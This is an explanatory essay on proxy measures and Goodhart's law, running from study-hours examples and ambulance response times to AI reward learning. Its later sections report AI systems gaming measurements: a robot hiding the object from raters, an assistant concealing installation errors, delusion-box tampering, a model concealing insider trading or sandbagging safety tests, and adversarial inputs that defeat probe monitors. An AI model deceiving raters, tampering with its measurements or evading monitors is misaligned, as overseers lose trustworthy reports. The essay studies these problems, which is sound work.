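# Specifying a utility function when outcomes are only partly known: proxy measures and what happens when they are maximised

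## States, outcomes, utility, and the gap between grades and knowledge

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome of a choice, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Decision theory, the field of philosophy and economics that studies how to choose well, uses these functions to advise agents, which can be people, schools, governments or computer programs. The standard advice is to choose the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

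The advice suits an agent that can see the results of its choices and knows what those results are worth. But people often care about something they cannot see, so they use a measurement in its place. Schools, for example, want students to learn, and look at exam grades. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists similar pairs: health and step counts, welfare and gross domestic product, good research and citation counts. Each measurement captures only part of what people care about, so an agent that maximises it can score highly and still get a poor result. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about how to specify a utility function so that this happens less often.

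### Actions, states and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. A decision like this has three parts. Acts are the things the agent can do (take the umbrella or leave it at home). States are things outside the agent's control that affect the result (rain or no rain). Outcomes are the results the agent cares about for their own sake (dry but carrying an umbrella, dry with free hands, or wet).

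The agent also needs a probability for each outcome and a utility for each outcome. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent chooses A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6, and a walker assigns a utility of 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry with an umbrella and 0 to being wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the result is the same in any weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore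 depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

The unit and zero point of a utility function do not affect how acts rank. If the walker multiplies every utility by the same positive number and then adds the same constant to each, the expected utility of every act changes in the same way, because the probabilities add up to one. Temperature is similar. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different units and zeros, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both scales. Decision theorists therefore treat a utility function as fixed only up to its scale and zero point.

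They agree less about what the numbers stand for. Bentham and Mill took utility to measure pleasure or happiness. Most contemporary decision theorists take it to measure preference, and the philosopher John Broome takes it to measure how good an outcome objectively is. If utility measures preference, it can seem that nobody has to write a utility function down, because mathematicians have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising some utility function. One such axiom is that an agent that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c.

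Neth replies that this gives very little guidance. The axioms require consistency but put no limit on what the agent wants, so an AI system could satisfy all of them and still kill everyone. Anyone who sets a goal for another agent needs more than consistency to decide what that goal should be.

The *true utility* is the function that ranks outcomes as the people concerned would if they knew everything relevant. A *proxy utility*, or proxy, is a simpler or measurable function that an agent maximises in its place. The true utility can cover moral, aesthetic or self-interested value, and it can be as complicated as people's values are. Comparing a proxy with the true utility makes sense even if nobody can write the true utility out.

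### Three kinds of partial knowledge

A student preparing for a chemistry exam may not know whether it will include a question on acids. This is uncertainty about the state, and probability is well suited to it. She can put the chance at 30 per cent, work out the expected utility of revising acids, and find out on the day whether the question comes up. If she keeps a record over many exams, she can also check whether the things she rates at 30 per cent happen about that often.

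How much chemistry the student has learned, however, is a *hidden outcome*, a part of the result that matters but that nobody observes directly, even after it has happened. The exam gives only a grade. The student can still put probabilities on what she knows, but if they are wrong, she can't correct them by observing her knowledge later. A teacher who believes that practising old exam papers teaches chemistry, and who sees only grades, will see the grades rise and take this as confirmation.

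An agent can also be unsure how to value an outcome that is fully known. Suppose a perfect test reveals everything two students know. One can derive every formula but is clumsy at applying them, and the other applies them easily but struggles to derive them. A teacher may still be unsure which result is better, or how much weight to give what a student will remember in ten years against a university place now. This uncertainty is about U in the formula, and more facts about the students would not remove it. Some philosophers hold that there are facts about value, or about what people prefer, and that an agent can assign probabilities to them as it does to rain. Even if they are right, these probabilities are much harder to assign and check than the probability of rain.

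Ordinary expected utility theory handles the first of these gaps well. People use proxies because outcomes are hidden or values are doubtful, and a proxy can mislead even an agent that is certain about the state. The model that Neth studies, by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, shows this. In their model, "state" has a different meaning, a complete description of the world as a list of numbers that the agent can change. The basic model contains no probabilities, only a true utility, a proxy and limited resources, yet the proxy and the true utility can still diverge.

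### Ten hours of study

In an invented example with no chance in it, a student has ten hours to divide between understanding the subject and drilling exam technique. Each hour spent on understanding adds 5 points to both her knowledge and her grade, while each hour of drill adds 1 point to her knowledge and 8 to her grade. If she spends y hours on drill and the rest on understanding, her knowledge is 50 − 4y and her grade is 50 + 3y. For simplicity, let knowledge be the true utility and the grade be the proxy.

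| Hours on understanding | Hours on drill | Knowledge | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 | 2 | 42 | 56 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 65 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Suppose a school wants to know whether grades are a good guide to knowledge. It studies a group of students who all happen to spend 80 per cent of their time on understanding and 20 per cent on drill, and who differ only in how long they work. A student who works h hours has knowledge of 4.2h and a grade of 5.6h. Knowledge is always three quarters of the grade, so the two are perfectly correlated, and no further analysis of these students would reveal a problem.

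The school then announces that it will reward high grades. A student with ten hours used to study like everyone else, which gave her a knowledge of 42 and a grade of 56. She now moves all her time to drill, and her grade rises to 80. Based on the old relationship between grades and knowledge, the school would expect her knowledge to be 60, but it is 10. Each hour she moved raised her grade by 3 points and lowered her knowledge by 4. This is *proxy failure*, in which the true utility falls as the agent pushes the proxy up.

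The perfect correlation arose from how the students happened to divide their time. Among students who all work ten hours but divide them differently, grade and knowledge are perfectly negatively correlated. Whether the grade is a good target also depends on which choices students have. If they could only work longer, and could not change the 80:20 split, rewarding grades would raise knowledge too, and the grade would be an excellent target.

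### Kinds of proxy

Proxies can differ from the true utility in several ways. Neth concentrates on the *subset proxy*, which depends on only some of the features that determine the true utility. If a chemistry course is meant to teach theory and laboratory work but ends in a written exam, the exam grade is a subset proxy. Laboratory skill is an *unmentioned feature* because it affects the true utility but not the proxy. Subset proxies are common because some features are easy to measure and others are difficult or impossible.

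A proxy can also include every feature that matters but give them the wrong weights. Suppose the course does examine laboratory work, and that it matters three times as much as theory to the people concerned. A final mark that weights the two scores equally would undervalue laboratory work. People often use equal weights because they don't know the right ones.

A proxy may also share no features with the true utility and only correlate with it. For example, a school might count library visits. Nobody values the visits themselves, but students who go more often may tend to know more.

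The same proxy can fall under more than one of these headings, depending on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is described by hours spent, the grade in the example has the wrong weights, because an hour of drill adds 8 points to the grade but only 1 to knowledge. If it is described by results, one could separate what the student can write in the exam hall from what she understands a year later. The grade responds only to what she writes in the exam hall, so it is a subset proxy. The choice of description matters because the main theorems on proxy failure apply most directly to subset proxies.

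### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was passing on an idea from Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability the year before. In her own example, the more a university expects its students to get an upper second-class degree, the less useful that degree is for telling them apart. The related Campbell's law concerns the corruption of social indicators that people use to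 make decisions.

Strictly read, Goodhart's law is only about the measure, not the outcome it is meant to track. Strathern's students may know as much chemistry as ever while their degrees become less informative. Proxy failure is the stronger claim that the outcome itself gets worse, so evidence for Goodhart's law is not necessarily evidence for proxy failure.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal and a measure. They imagine a regulator (whoever uses the measure) accepting only cases that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold is one way to increase *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly choices favour high proxy values.

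The *regressional* variant is the simplest, because it needs only noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest scores also favours lucky errors. Suppose that knowledge in a class averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, that luck on the day has the same spread, and that both follow a bell curve. A student who scores 80 then has an expected knowledge of only 65, since on average half of her lead over the class is luck. She is still the best choice for a scholarship, provided that nobody mistakes her score for her knowledge. Every inexact measure has this effect, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats it as the easiest variant to overcome, because the score can be marked down using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence.

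The harm from the noise depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model of a goal plus an error and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. If extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the relationship can reverse among the highest scores, so that higher scores go with less of the goal. As a rough illustration, suppose a few students saw the exam paper in advance and gained an enormous number of marks. The top of the list would then consist mostly of those students.

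In the *extremal* variant, high scores occur in circumstances unlike those in which anyone checked the measure. Sometimes the original relationship was too simple. A university that has only seen applicants who study up to 20 hours a week might notice that those who study more know more. If it then picks an applicant who studies 90 hours, exhaustion, which had no visible effect at 20, may outweigh the benefit of the extra study. In other cases the relationship was correct but changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limits. An exam marked out of 100 has a similar limit, because near the top the score stops rising with knowledge and mostly reflects who made the fewest slips. *Embedded Agency* points out that a sharp change like this is harder to anticipate than noise, because it may appear only when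 someone optimises harder than before.

So far the regulator has only selected among students. The *causal* variant arises when the regulator acts on them and the action breaks the link between grades and knowledge. The simplest example is a teacher who changes the grades, which adds nothing to what students have learned. A less obvious example is a teacher who gives every student the same model essay to memorise. Students normally write a good essay, and so earn a good grade, because they understand the material, but now they can do so without understanding it. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests were correlated partly because of those skills, and the training will probably weaken that correlation. This doesn't necessarily leave students worse off, but more of the same training may bring little benefit.

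*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained to get high scores from an automatic scorer, uses answer length to illustrate the causal variant. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long, a scorer may learn to reward length. A system that chooses answers by that score will then produce longer answers that are no better.

The *adversarial* variant involves other agents with their own goals, who may act even without an incentive from the regulator. For example, a tutoring company can coach its clients for the test a university uses to select students, and the university then fills its places with those clients. When the regulator creates the incentive, the result is usually called the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to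 breed them. The 2022 study of automatic scorers left adversarial effects aside because its models were too weak to manipulate the scorer on purpose. It also warned that its results might not hold once models could.

The case of the student with ten hours closely fits the cobra effect. The school ignored drill because it had always taken up a fixed share of everyone's time. When the school began to reward grades, she changed that share. If she had set herself a target grade, with no reward from anyone, the same change would count as causal.

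*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the four categories, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that the regressional variant, which concerns noise, does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection looks right historically, because Goodhart was writing about relationships that break when someone uses them for control, and noise is present whether or not anyone does. Separating noise from the other mechanisms is still useful in practice, because the remedy for noise does little against them. If the school had applied Bayes' rule to the student's grade of 80, using everything it had learned from the 80:20 students, it would still have put her knowledge at 60.

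Proposals for what to do about this fall into five broad views:

1. Put the utility on the hidden outcome, so that the student's goal is knowledge and her grade counts only as evidence about it.
2. Keep a measure as the goal, and choose and weight it so carefully that the easiest way to raise it also produces what people want.
3. Distrust every fixed measure, because one that leaves out something important will eventually do harm if an agent keeps maximising it.
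4. Keep the agent uncertain about the utility, so that it treats any goal it receives as a clue to what people want and goes on learning from them.
5. Limit how hard the agent optimises the measure, for instance by keeping it close to the ordinary behaviour in which grades and knowledge still rise together.

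## The first view: put the utility on the hidden outcome and infer it from the measurements

Decision analysts help organisations with choices such as where to build an airport or how much blood a hospital should stock. They assign utility to whatever people care about for its own sake and treat measurements only as evidence about it. A school that cares about knowledge would therefore work out how much knowledge each grade indicates.

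Keeney's survey *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) divides a decision analysis into four steps. The analyst structures the problem, assigns probabilities to the possible consequences of each option, assigns utilities to those consequences, and compares the options by expected utility. Keeney considered assigning utilities the weakest step. Analysts could already simulate what a policy would do, but decision makers usually weighed the results informally.

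### Proxy attributes

In this field, an attribute is a scale that measures how far a decision achieves an objective. Baecher (1975), in *Comments on Decision Objectives and Attributes for the Nuclear Siting Study*, distinguishes natural attributes from proxy attributes. A natural attribute follows directly from the objective, as the amount of heat released does when the objective is to release less waste heat into rivers. A proxy attribute only correlates with the objective. For example, pollution studies often use the concentration of a pollutant in place of the illness it causes, because concentration is easier to measure.

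Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa discussed proxy attributes at length in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). One of their examples is an ambulance service, which wants its patients to survive and recover but usually judges itself by response time, the minutes between the call and the ambulance's arrival.

A short response time has no value in itself. Its value to the service is the average utility of what happens to patients after it:

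v(m) = Σ P(o | m) × U(o)

Here m is the reading (the response time), and v(m) is the expected true utility given that reading. If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, then v(m) is the probability that a patient survives after a response time of m.

*Response time effectiveness*, a study of an urban ambulance service, found that 1.58 per cent of patients died when the ambulance took more than five minutes, against 0.51 per cent when it took less. Beyond five minutes the risk was roughly flat. So v(m) drops at around five minutes and then hardly changes. An ambulance that arrives after seven minutes is worth about as much as one that arrives after twelve.

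This can reverse a decision. Imagine one service that reaches 40 per cent of its patients in four minutes and the rest in twelve, and another that reaches everyone in seven. The second has the better average, 7 minutes against 8.8. But if the study's figures apply to both, the first service would lose about 115 patients in every 10,000 and the second 158. (The study was observational, so other differences between the calls may explain part of the gap in deaths.)

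Baecher made a similar point about radiation. The nuclear study proposed to add the average dose from accidents to the dose from routine releases, and to judge a site by the total. That is correct only if harm is proportional to the dose. If a dose ten times as large does more than ten times the harm, the average understates the harm from the worst accidents. Baecher recommended putting utilities on illness and death, and using probabilities to link them to the dose.

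He also thought that people find illness easier to judge than radiation doses, which mean little to anyone without training, and that their preferences about illness are more stable. National standards for radiation exposure had changed as scientists learned more about its effects, but he doubted that attitudes to illness and death had changed as much. If the utility is on illness, a new discovery about radiation changes only the probabilities, not the utility function.

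Putting the utility on outcomes can also show that a measurement contains little information. The British ambulance association AACE, reporting on University of Sheffield research, says that fewer than 10 per cent of calls are life-threatening and time-critical emergencies. For most other patients v(m) is probably close to flat, so a service that wants to know how well it treats them has to measure something else.

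### How people weight a proxy

People often skip this calculation and assign a utility directly to the proxy. Keeney and Raiffa argued that this may be too hard to do consistently, because it means working out simultaneously how the proxy relates to the objective and how much the objective is worth.

Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, tested this claim. Each participant made two sets of judgements about pollution control, trading off cost against pollution-related illness in one set and against emissions, an indirect measure of illness, in the other. Under expected utility theory, the weight a person should give to emissions depends on how much weight they give to illness and how strongly emissions affect it. Nearly every participant gave emissions more weight than that. The bias was large, and in a simulated policy decision it led to a substantial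 loss of expected utility.

The study compared three explanations: people might replace the proxy with their best guess about the outcome, assume the worst case, or rely on a general attitude about which objective matters more. The results strongly favoured the last. For example, even if the strictest policy available would prevent only 20 of 1,000 illnesses, someone who feels that health matters more than money may give emissions a heavy weight without asking how much illness the policy would prevent.

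*Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* (Butler, Dyer and Jia, 2006) studies how people can choose between options described by a list of attributes. In its simulations, decision makers who first predicted how each option would perform on their real objectives, and then valued those objectives, did better than those who weighted the attributes directly.

These studies are good evidence that people should calculate the value of a proxy rather than guess it. But they assume the link between the proxy and the outcome is known, and in many decisions it isn't.

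### When a reading can stand in for the outcome

The value v(m) is an average over everything that tends to follow the reading m, whatever the agent did to produce it. To choose between actions, an agent needs the probability of each outcome given both the reading and the action A:

EU(A) = Σₘ P(m | A) × Σₒ P(o | m, A) × U(o)

Suppose P(o | m, A) is the same for every available action. The inner sum is then v(m), and the formula becomes

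EU(A) = Σₘ P(m | A) × v(m)

The validity condition holds when, once the reading is fixed, the choice of action makes no further difference to the outcome, or at least to its expected utility. The agent can then ignore the outcomes and maximise the average value of v, and it will choose exactly as it would with the full formula. An ambulance service plausibly meets the condition if it reaches patients faster by opening more stations, but it does not if it sends motorcyclists without defibrillators, because the survival figures came from properly equipped ambulances.

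The study-hours example shows how badly an agent can do when the condition fails. The records of the 80:20 students give v(g) = 0.75g. For a student who spends y of her ten hours on drill, this formula predicts knowledge of 0.75 × (50 + 3y) = 37.5 + 2.25y, which rises with y. An agent that values only knowledge, but infers it with this formula, will therefore choose ten hours of drill and end up with knowledge of 10 instead of the 60 it expected.

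An agent that also conditions on the hours avoids this mistake. Only drill raises the grade by more than it raises knowledge, and the gap is 7 points an hour, so knowledge equals the grade minus 7 points for each hour of drill. After ten hours of drill, a grade of 80 indicates knowledge of 80 − 70 = 10. The agent therefore expects knowledge of 50 − 4y and chooses no drill.

The hard part is learning the second formula. The school's records can't provide it, because every student in them spends a fifth of the time on drill. Any formula of the form

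knowledge = a × grade + b × hours of drill, with b = 21 − 28a

fits all of those students perfectly. With a = 0.75 it is the simple formula, and with a = 1 it is the correct one. More students of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

Suppose the agent gives the simple formula a probability of p and the correct one 1 − p. Its expected knowledge is then p(37.5 + 2.25y) + (1 − p)(50 − 4y), which rises with y whenever p is above 0.64. An agent that is 70 per cent confident in the simple formula will therefore spend all ten hours on drill. The resulting grade of 80 is consistent with both formulas, so the agent will stay 70 per cent confident. To find out which formula is correct, someone would have to assess knowledge in another way, perhaps with long interviews, among students who divide their time differently.

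### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to test a drug without waiting years to see who dies. They often use a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of the outcome that matters to patients. The statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is legitimate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For this, the surrogate has to carry information about the outcome, and it has to capture the whole effect of the treatment:

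P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

This is the decision analyst's validity condition with the treatment as the action.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case in which inferring the hidden outcome from a measurement failed. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, believing this would save lives. CAST first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned those whose irregular beats were suppressed to a drug or a placebo.

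Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). Disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, accounted for 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

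Irregular beats predicted death in untreated patients. But the drugs could also provoke fatal rhythms, and this harm did not show up in the count of irregular beats. Showing that the surrogate itself causes better outcomes would not have ruled this out. *Criteria for Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate improves the outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

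Prentice's criterion is also hard to use. To check it for a new drug, researchers need to know the final outcomes of patients taking it, but the surrogate was supposed to let them avoid waiting for those outcomes. They can instead look at many treatments that work in different ways. Doctors trust blood pressure as a surrogate because several kinds of drug have lowered it and also reduced strokes in trials. This makes it more likely that the next drug that lowers blood pressure will also reduce strokes, but that drug may have a side effect that none of the others had.

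### Agents that can alter their own measurements

An AI system may be able to change its measurements directly. In *reinforcement learning*, a common way of training such systems, the agent receives a number called the reward after it acts, and learns to act in ways that increase it. The reward is a measurement, much like a grade.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device between an agent and the world that the agent can program to change its own observations. A student with a delusion box could make every report card show full marks. Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents that learn and plan as well as possible but value different things.

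| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by what it observes | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out theories about the world | No |

The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show the highest reward, and the goal-seeking agent programs it to show that the goal has been reached. The prediction-seeking agent makes its observations constant so that it can always predict them. The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use the box because it already knows what the box would show.

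No computer could run these agents exactly, so the argument is about what such goals favour, not how existing systems behave. The knowledge-seeking agent is not a practical solution either. It avoids deluding itself, but its only goal is to learn, whatever happens to people.

Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Its utility function covers its whole history of actions and observations, in place of the reward. If the agent reprograms a sensor, that action is part of the history, so the utility function can assign a low value to any perfect report card that follows. (Dewey also proposed letting the agent learn the utility function itself, which is the fourth view.)

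Bill Hibbard brought this closer to decision analysis in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). His agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the environment in that model. If the agent uses a delusion box, the model should show that the box changed the observation but not the environment, so the utility does not rise.

Probability theory explains why this works when the model is right. Before it acts, the agent can calculate the expected utility for each reading it might get, and average these over the readings:

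Σₘ P(m | A) × E(U | m, A) = E(U | A)

The average is always the expected utility of the action. An agent that takes its own tampering into account therefore can't expect to gain by changing a reading, unless the change also affects the outcome. Hibbard argued that, under the usual assumptions, the agent would not choose to rewrite its utility function either, because it would judge the rewrite by its current one.

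The method depends on the agent's model being right about the effects of tampering. An agent that used the simple formula for knowledge would still choose ten hours of drill, even if its designers had carefully put the utility on knowledge. Hibbard also acknowledged that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what they value and hope the description matches something in the model. The method therefore can't work in every possible environment, though he expected it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world.

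### Finding the outcome in a learned model

Even having coffee, which is surely no harder to define than knowledge of chemistry, is difficult to describe in this way. *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, an online discussion, considers an AI system whose utility is 1 if its owner has coffee and 0 otherwise. One could try to define "having coffee" by the positions and properties of atoms, but this is like defining a cat by the values of pixels, which nobody has managed to do well. One could also give the instruction in English, but the system would then need the goal of turning English sentences into utility functions and maximising them, which is even harder to write down. Training the system by telling it after each attempt whether it succeeded avoids the definition, but then nobody has specified the utility function in advance. One reply estimates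 that getting from a formal goal to the real world is most of the difficulty of AI alignment.

A good description may also stop working when an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one, a problem Peter de Blanc considered in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model. Suppose an agent values knowledge, which its first model represents as a single number, then adopts a model with separate quantities for recall, problem solving and the ability to explain. The old utility function assigns no value to any combination of these, so the agent can't plan until it has a new utility function.

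De Blanc suggested looking for a mapping between the two models' states that makes the models behave as similarly as possible, then using it to transfer the utilities from one model to the other. He tried this on small examples, and it is a reasonable start. But states that behave similarly can still differ in ways people care about. A mapping based only on behaviour could treat a student who understands the subject and one who has memorised it as the same if they have acted alike so far.

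John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that the trouble starts with human values, because people care about latent variables. These are things that people don't observe directly but use to explain what they do observe, such as knowledge or another person's happiness. They are variables in people's models of the world, and an AI system could predict every observation as well as a person does, or better, without having any variables that correspond to them. In the extreme case, a variable may correspond to nothing in the world, as when someone wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be content.

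Wentworth and David Lorell gave a partial answer in *Natural Latents* (2025). They asked when two agents that make the same predictions, but explain them with different latent variables, must have variables such that one is a function of the other. They proved that this holds for a variable that meets two conditions: separate parts of the data are independent of each other given the variable, and each part alone is enough to determine it. For example, once you know a coin's bias, the first thousand tosses give no further information about the next thousand, and either set is enough to estimate the bias closely. The theorems still hold approximately when the conditions do, and without further assumptions no weaker conditions would guarantee that one agent's variable is a function of the other's.

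Knowledge of chemistry probably does not meet these conditions. Two exams on different topics test different parts of what a student knows, so neither is enough to infer all of it. The two grades will also be correlated among students with the same knowledge, because drill raises both. The result is most useful for outcomes that have many independent, measurable effects.

A comment in another online discussion, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, questions whether an agent always has a separate model to attach a utility to. The theorems behind expected utility imply only that a consistent agent acts as if it forms beliefs and then chooses by them. Inside the agent, a single process may do both. The comment's example is the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings. If a trained neural network also combines the two, Hibbard's first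 step might not produce anything his second step could use.

### Asking the system what it knows

An alternative is to train the system to answer questions about the outcome. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center analysed this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault while the owners watch the diamond inside through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, so that the owners see nothing wrong. Because the system predicts the effects of its actions in great detail, it may well represent the fact that the diamond has gone.

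The owners could train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the system's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they know the answer. The reporter might learn to translate the information in that state, or it might learn to predict what a person looking at the camera would believe and give that as its answer. These two possible reporters agree in every training case where the person's belief is correct, but disagree when the picture covers the lens. Similarly, the two formulas for knowledge agreed about every student in the school's records.

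Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a way each of a series of training methods could fail. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case. Experimenters ask the easier question of whether simple methods work on existing systems.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger and colleagues built four text datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success even though the outcome did not occur. The task was to detect these false successes using a language model that predicts the measurements well. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

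Mallen and colleagues obtained more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text, then trained probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input) to pick out the correct answer. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the performance lost when the models answered untruthfully, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on.

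Probes have also detected some kinds of deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested them on a language model that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. Their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses when they set its threshold to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. They still judged this too weak to be a robust defence.

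The researchers in these experiments knew the truth and could check the answers, which nobody can do with the vault. A probe's output is also a measurement, so the validity condition applies to it, and the output may stop matching the truth if something selects for a good reading. Bailey and colleagues showed this for probes that detect harmful requests, in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024). They searched for inputs that fooled the probes, and cut the share of harmful requests the probes caught from 100 per cent to zero, while the model still complied with 90 per cent of the requests. A probe that works well as a check on a finished system could therefore stop working if developers trained the system to satisfy it.

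### Human raters who see only part of what happened

Developers train many current AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, a program learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways that get a high predicted score. This assumes that people can see what the system did. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people who rated it.

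*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) develops a theory of such cases. In its model, a rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. The system therefore learns to maximise v(m), where m is what the rater sees and v is calculated with the rater's probabilities.

The average value that raters believe they are getting can be written as

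believed value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose the system finds the behaviour with the highest believed value, but a different behaviour has the highest true value. Compared with the truly best behaviour, the one the system finds has a lower true value and a believed value at least as high, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*, and they call giving up true value to reduce underestimation *overjustification*.

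One example is an AI assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log of its output. The assistant can hide error messages so that a failed installation looks like a success, which is deceptive inflation. It can also print a long log to prove that a successful installation worked, even though the user would prefer a short one. This is overjustification, which leaves the user worse off without misleading anyone.

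A decision analyst would model what the raters could see and use that model to infer what they value from their feedback. Suppose a short log leaves a rater thinking that success and hidden failure are equally likely, while a detailed log leaves her 90 per cent sure of success. If her choices imply that she values the detailed log 4 points more, ignoring the effort of reading it, then she must value success 10 points more than failure, because the detailed log raises her probability of success by 0.4 and 0.4 × 10 = 4. If every log left her at 50:50, we could not infer from her choices how much she prefers success. Lang and colleagues proved that feedback sometimes identifies the raters' values completely, apart from the zero point, but that in other realistic cases no amount of feedback can remove all the ambiguity.

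The remedy also requires the developers to know what the raters believe. If the rater in the example was really 70 per cent sure of success after the detailed log, the same 4 points would mean that success is worth 20 points more than failure. Lang and Patrick Forré tried to relax this requirement in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They showed that the developers don't need an exact model of the rater's beliefs if their model is flexible enough to cover the true beliefs and values, and the feedback removes the remaining ambiguity. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, which would only work if those representations include the things the raters have in mind.

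## The second view: choose and weight the measure well

To infer a hidden outcome from its measurements, an agent needs a model of how those measurements come about. Most schools and companies don't have one. They have a few measures to choose from, and people who will respond to whichever ones are rewarded. Supporters of the second view accept this, so they keep a measure as the goal and concentrate on choosing it, weighting it and deciding how much should depend on it.

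Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, updating a 1975 article, observed that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting almost everything else. A university that hopes for good teaching but promotes lecturers for their publications should therefore expect them to concentrate on publishing. The lecturers are responding sensibly, so the remedy is to change what the university rewards.

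That is harder when the university can't measure good teaching. Economists have studied how strongly to reward what can be measured when other things matter too.

### Why effort moves to the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover, and thought a fixed salary would do less damage.

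Their model has a principal, who benefits from the work, and an agent, who does it. The agent decides how much effort to put into each task. Effort has a personal cost to the agent, brings the principal a benefit, and produces measurements that contain random noise. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured point. Noise makes this pay risky, which the agent dislikes. The principal looks for the rates that maximise

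surplus = benefit − cost of effort − cost of risk

The fixed sum only divides this surplus between the two of them, so it doesn't affect the best rates.

Suppose a teacher can spend time on basic skills, which a test measures, or on higher-order thinking, which no test measures. She does some of both without extra pay. If the school starts paying for test scores, she spends more hours on basic skills, until the pay for a little more effort just makes up for that effort. The extra hours leave her with less time and energy, so teaching higher-order thinking becomes harder for her and she does less of it.

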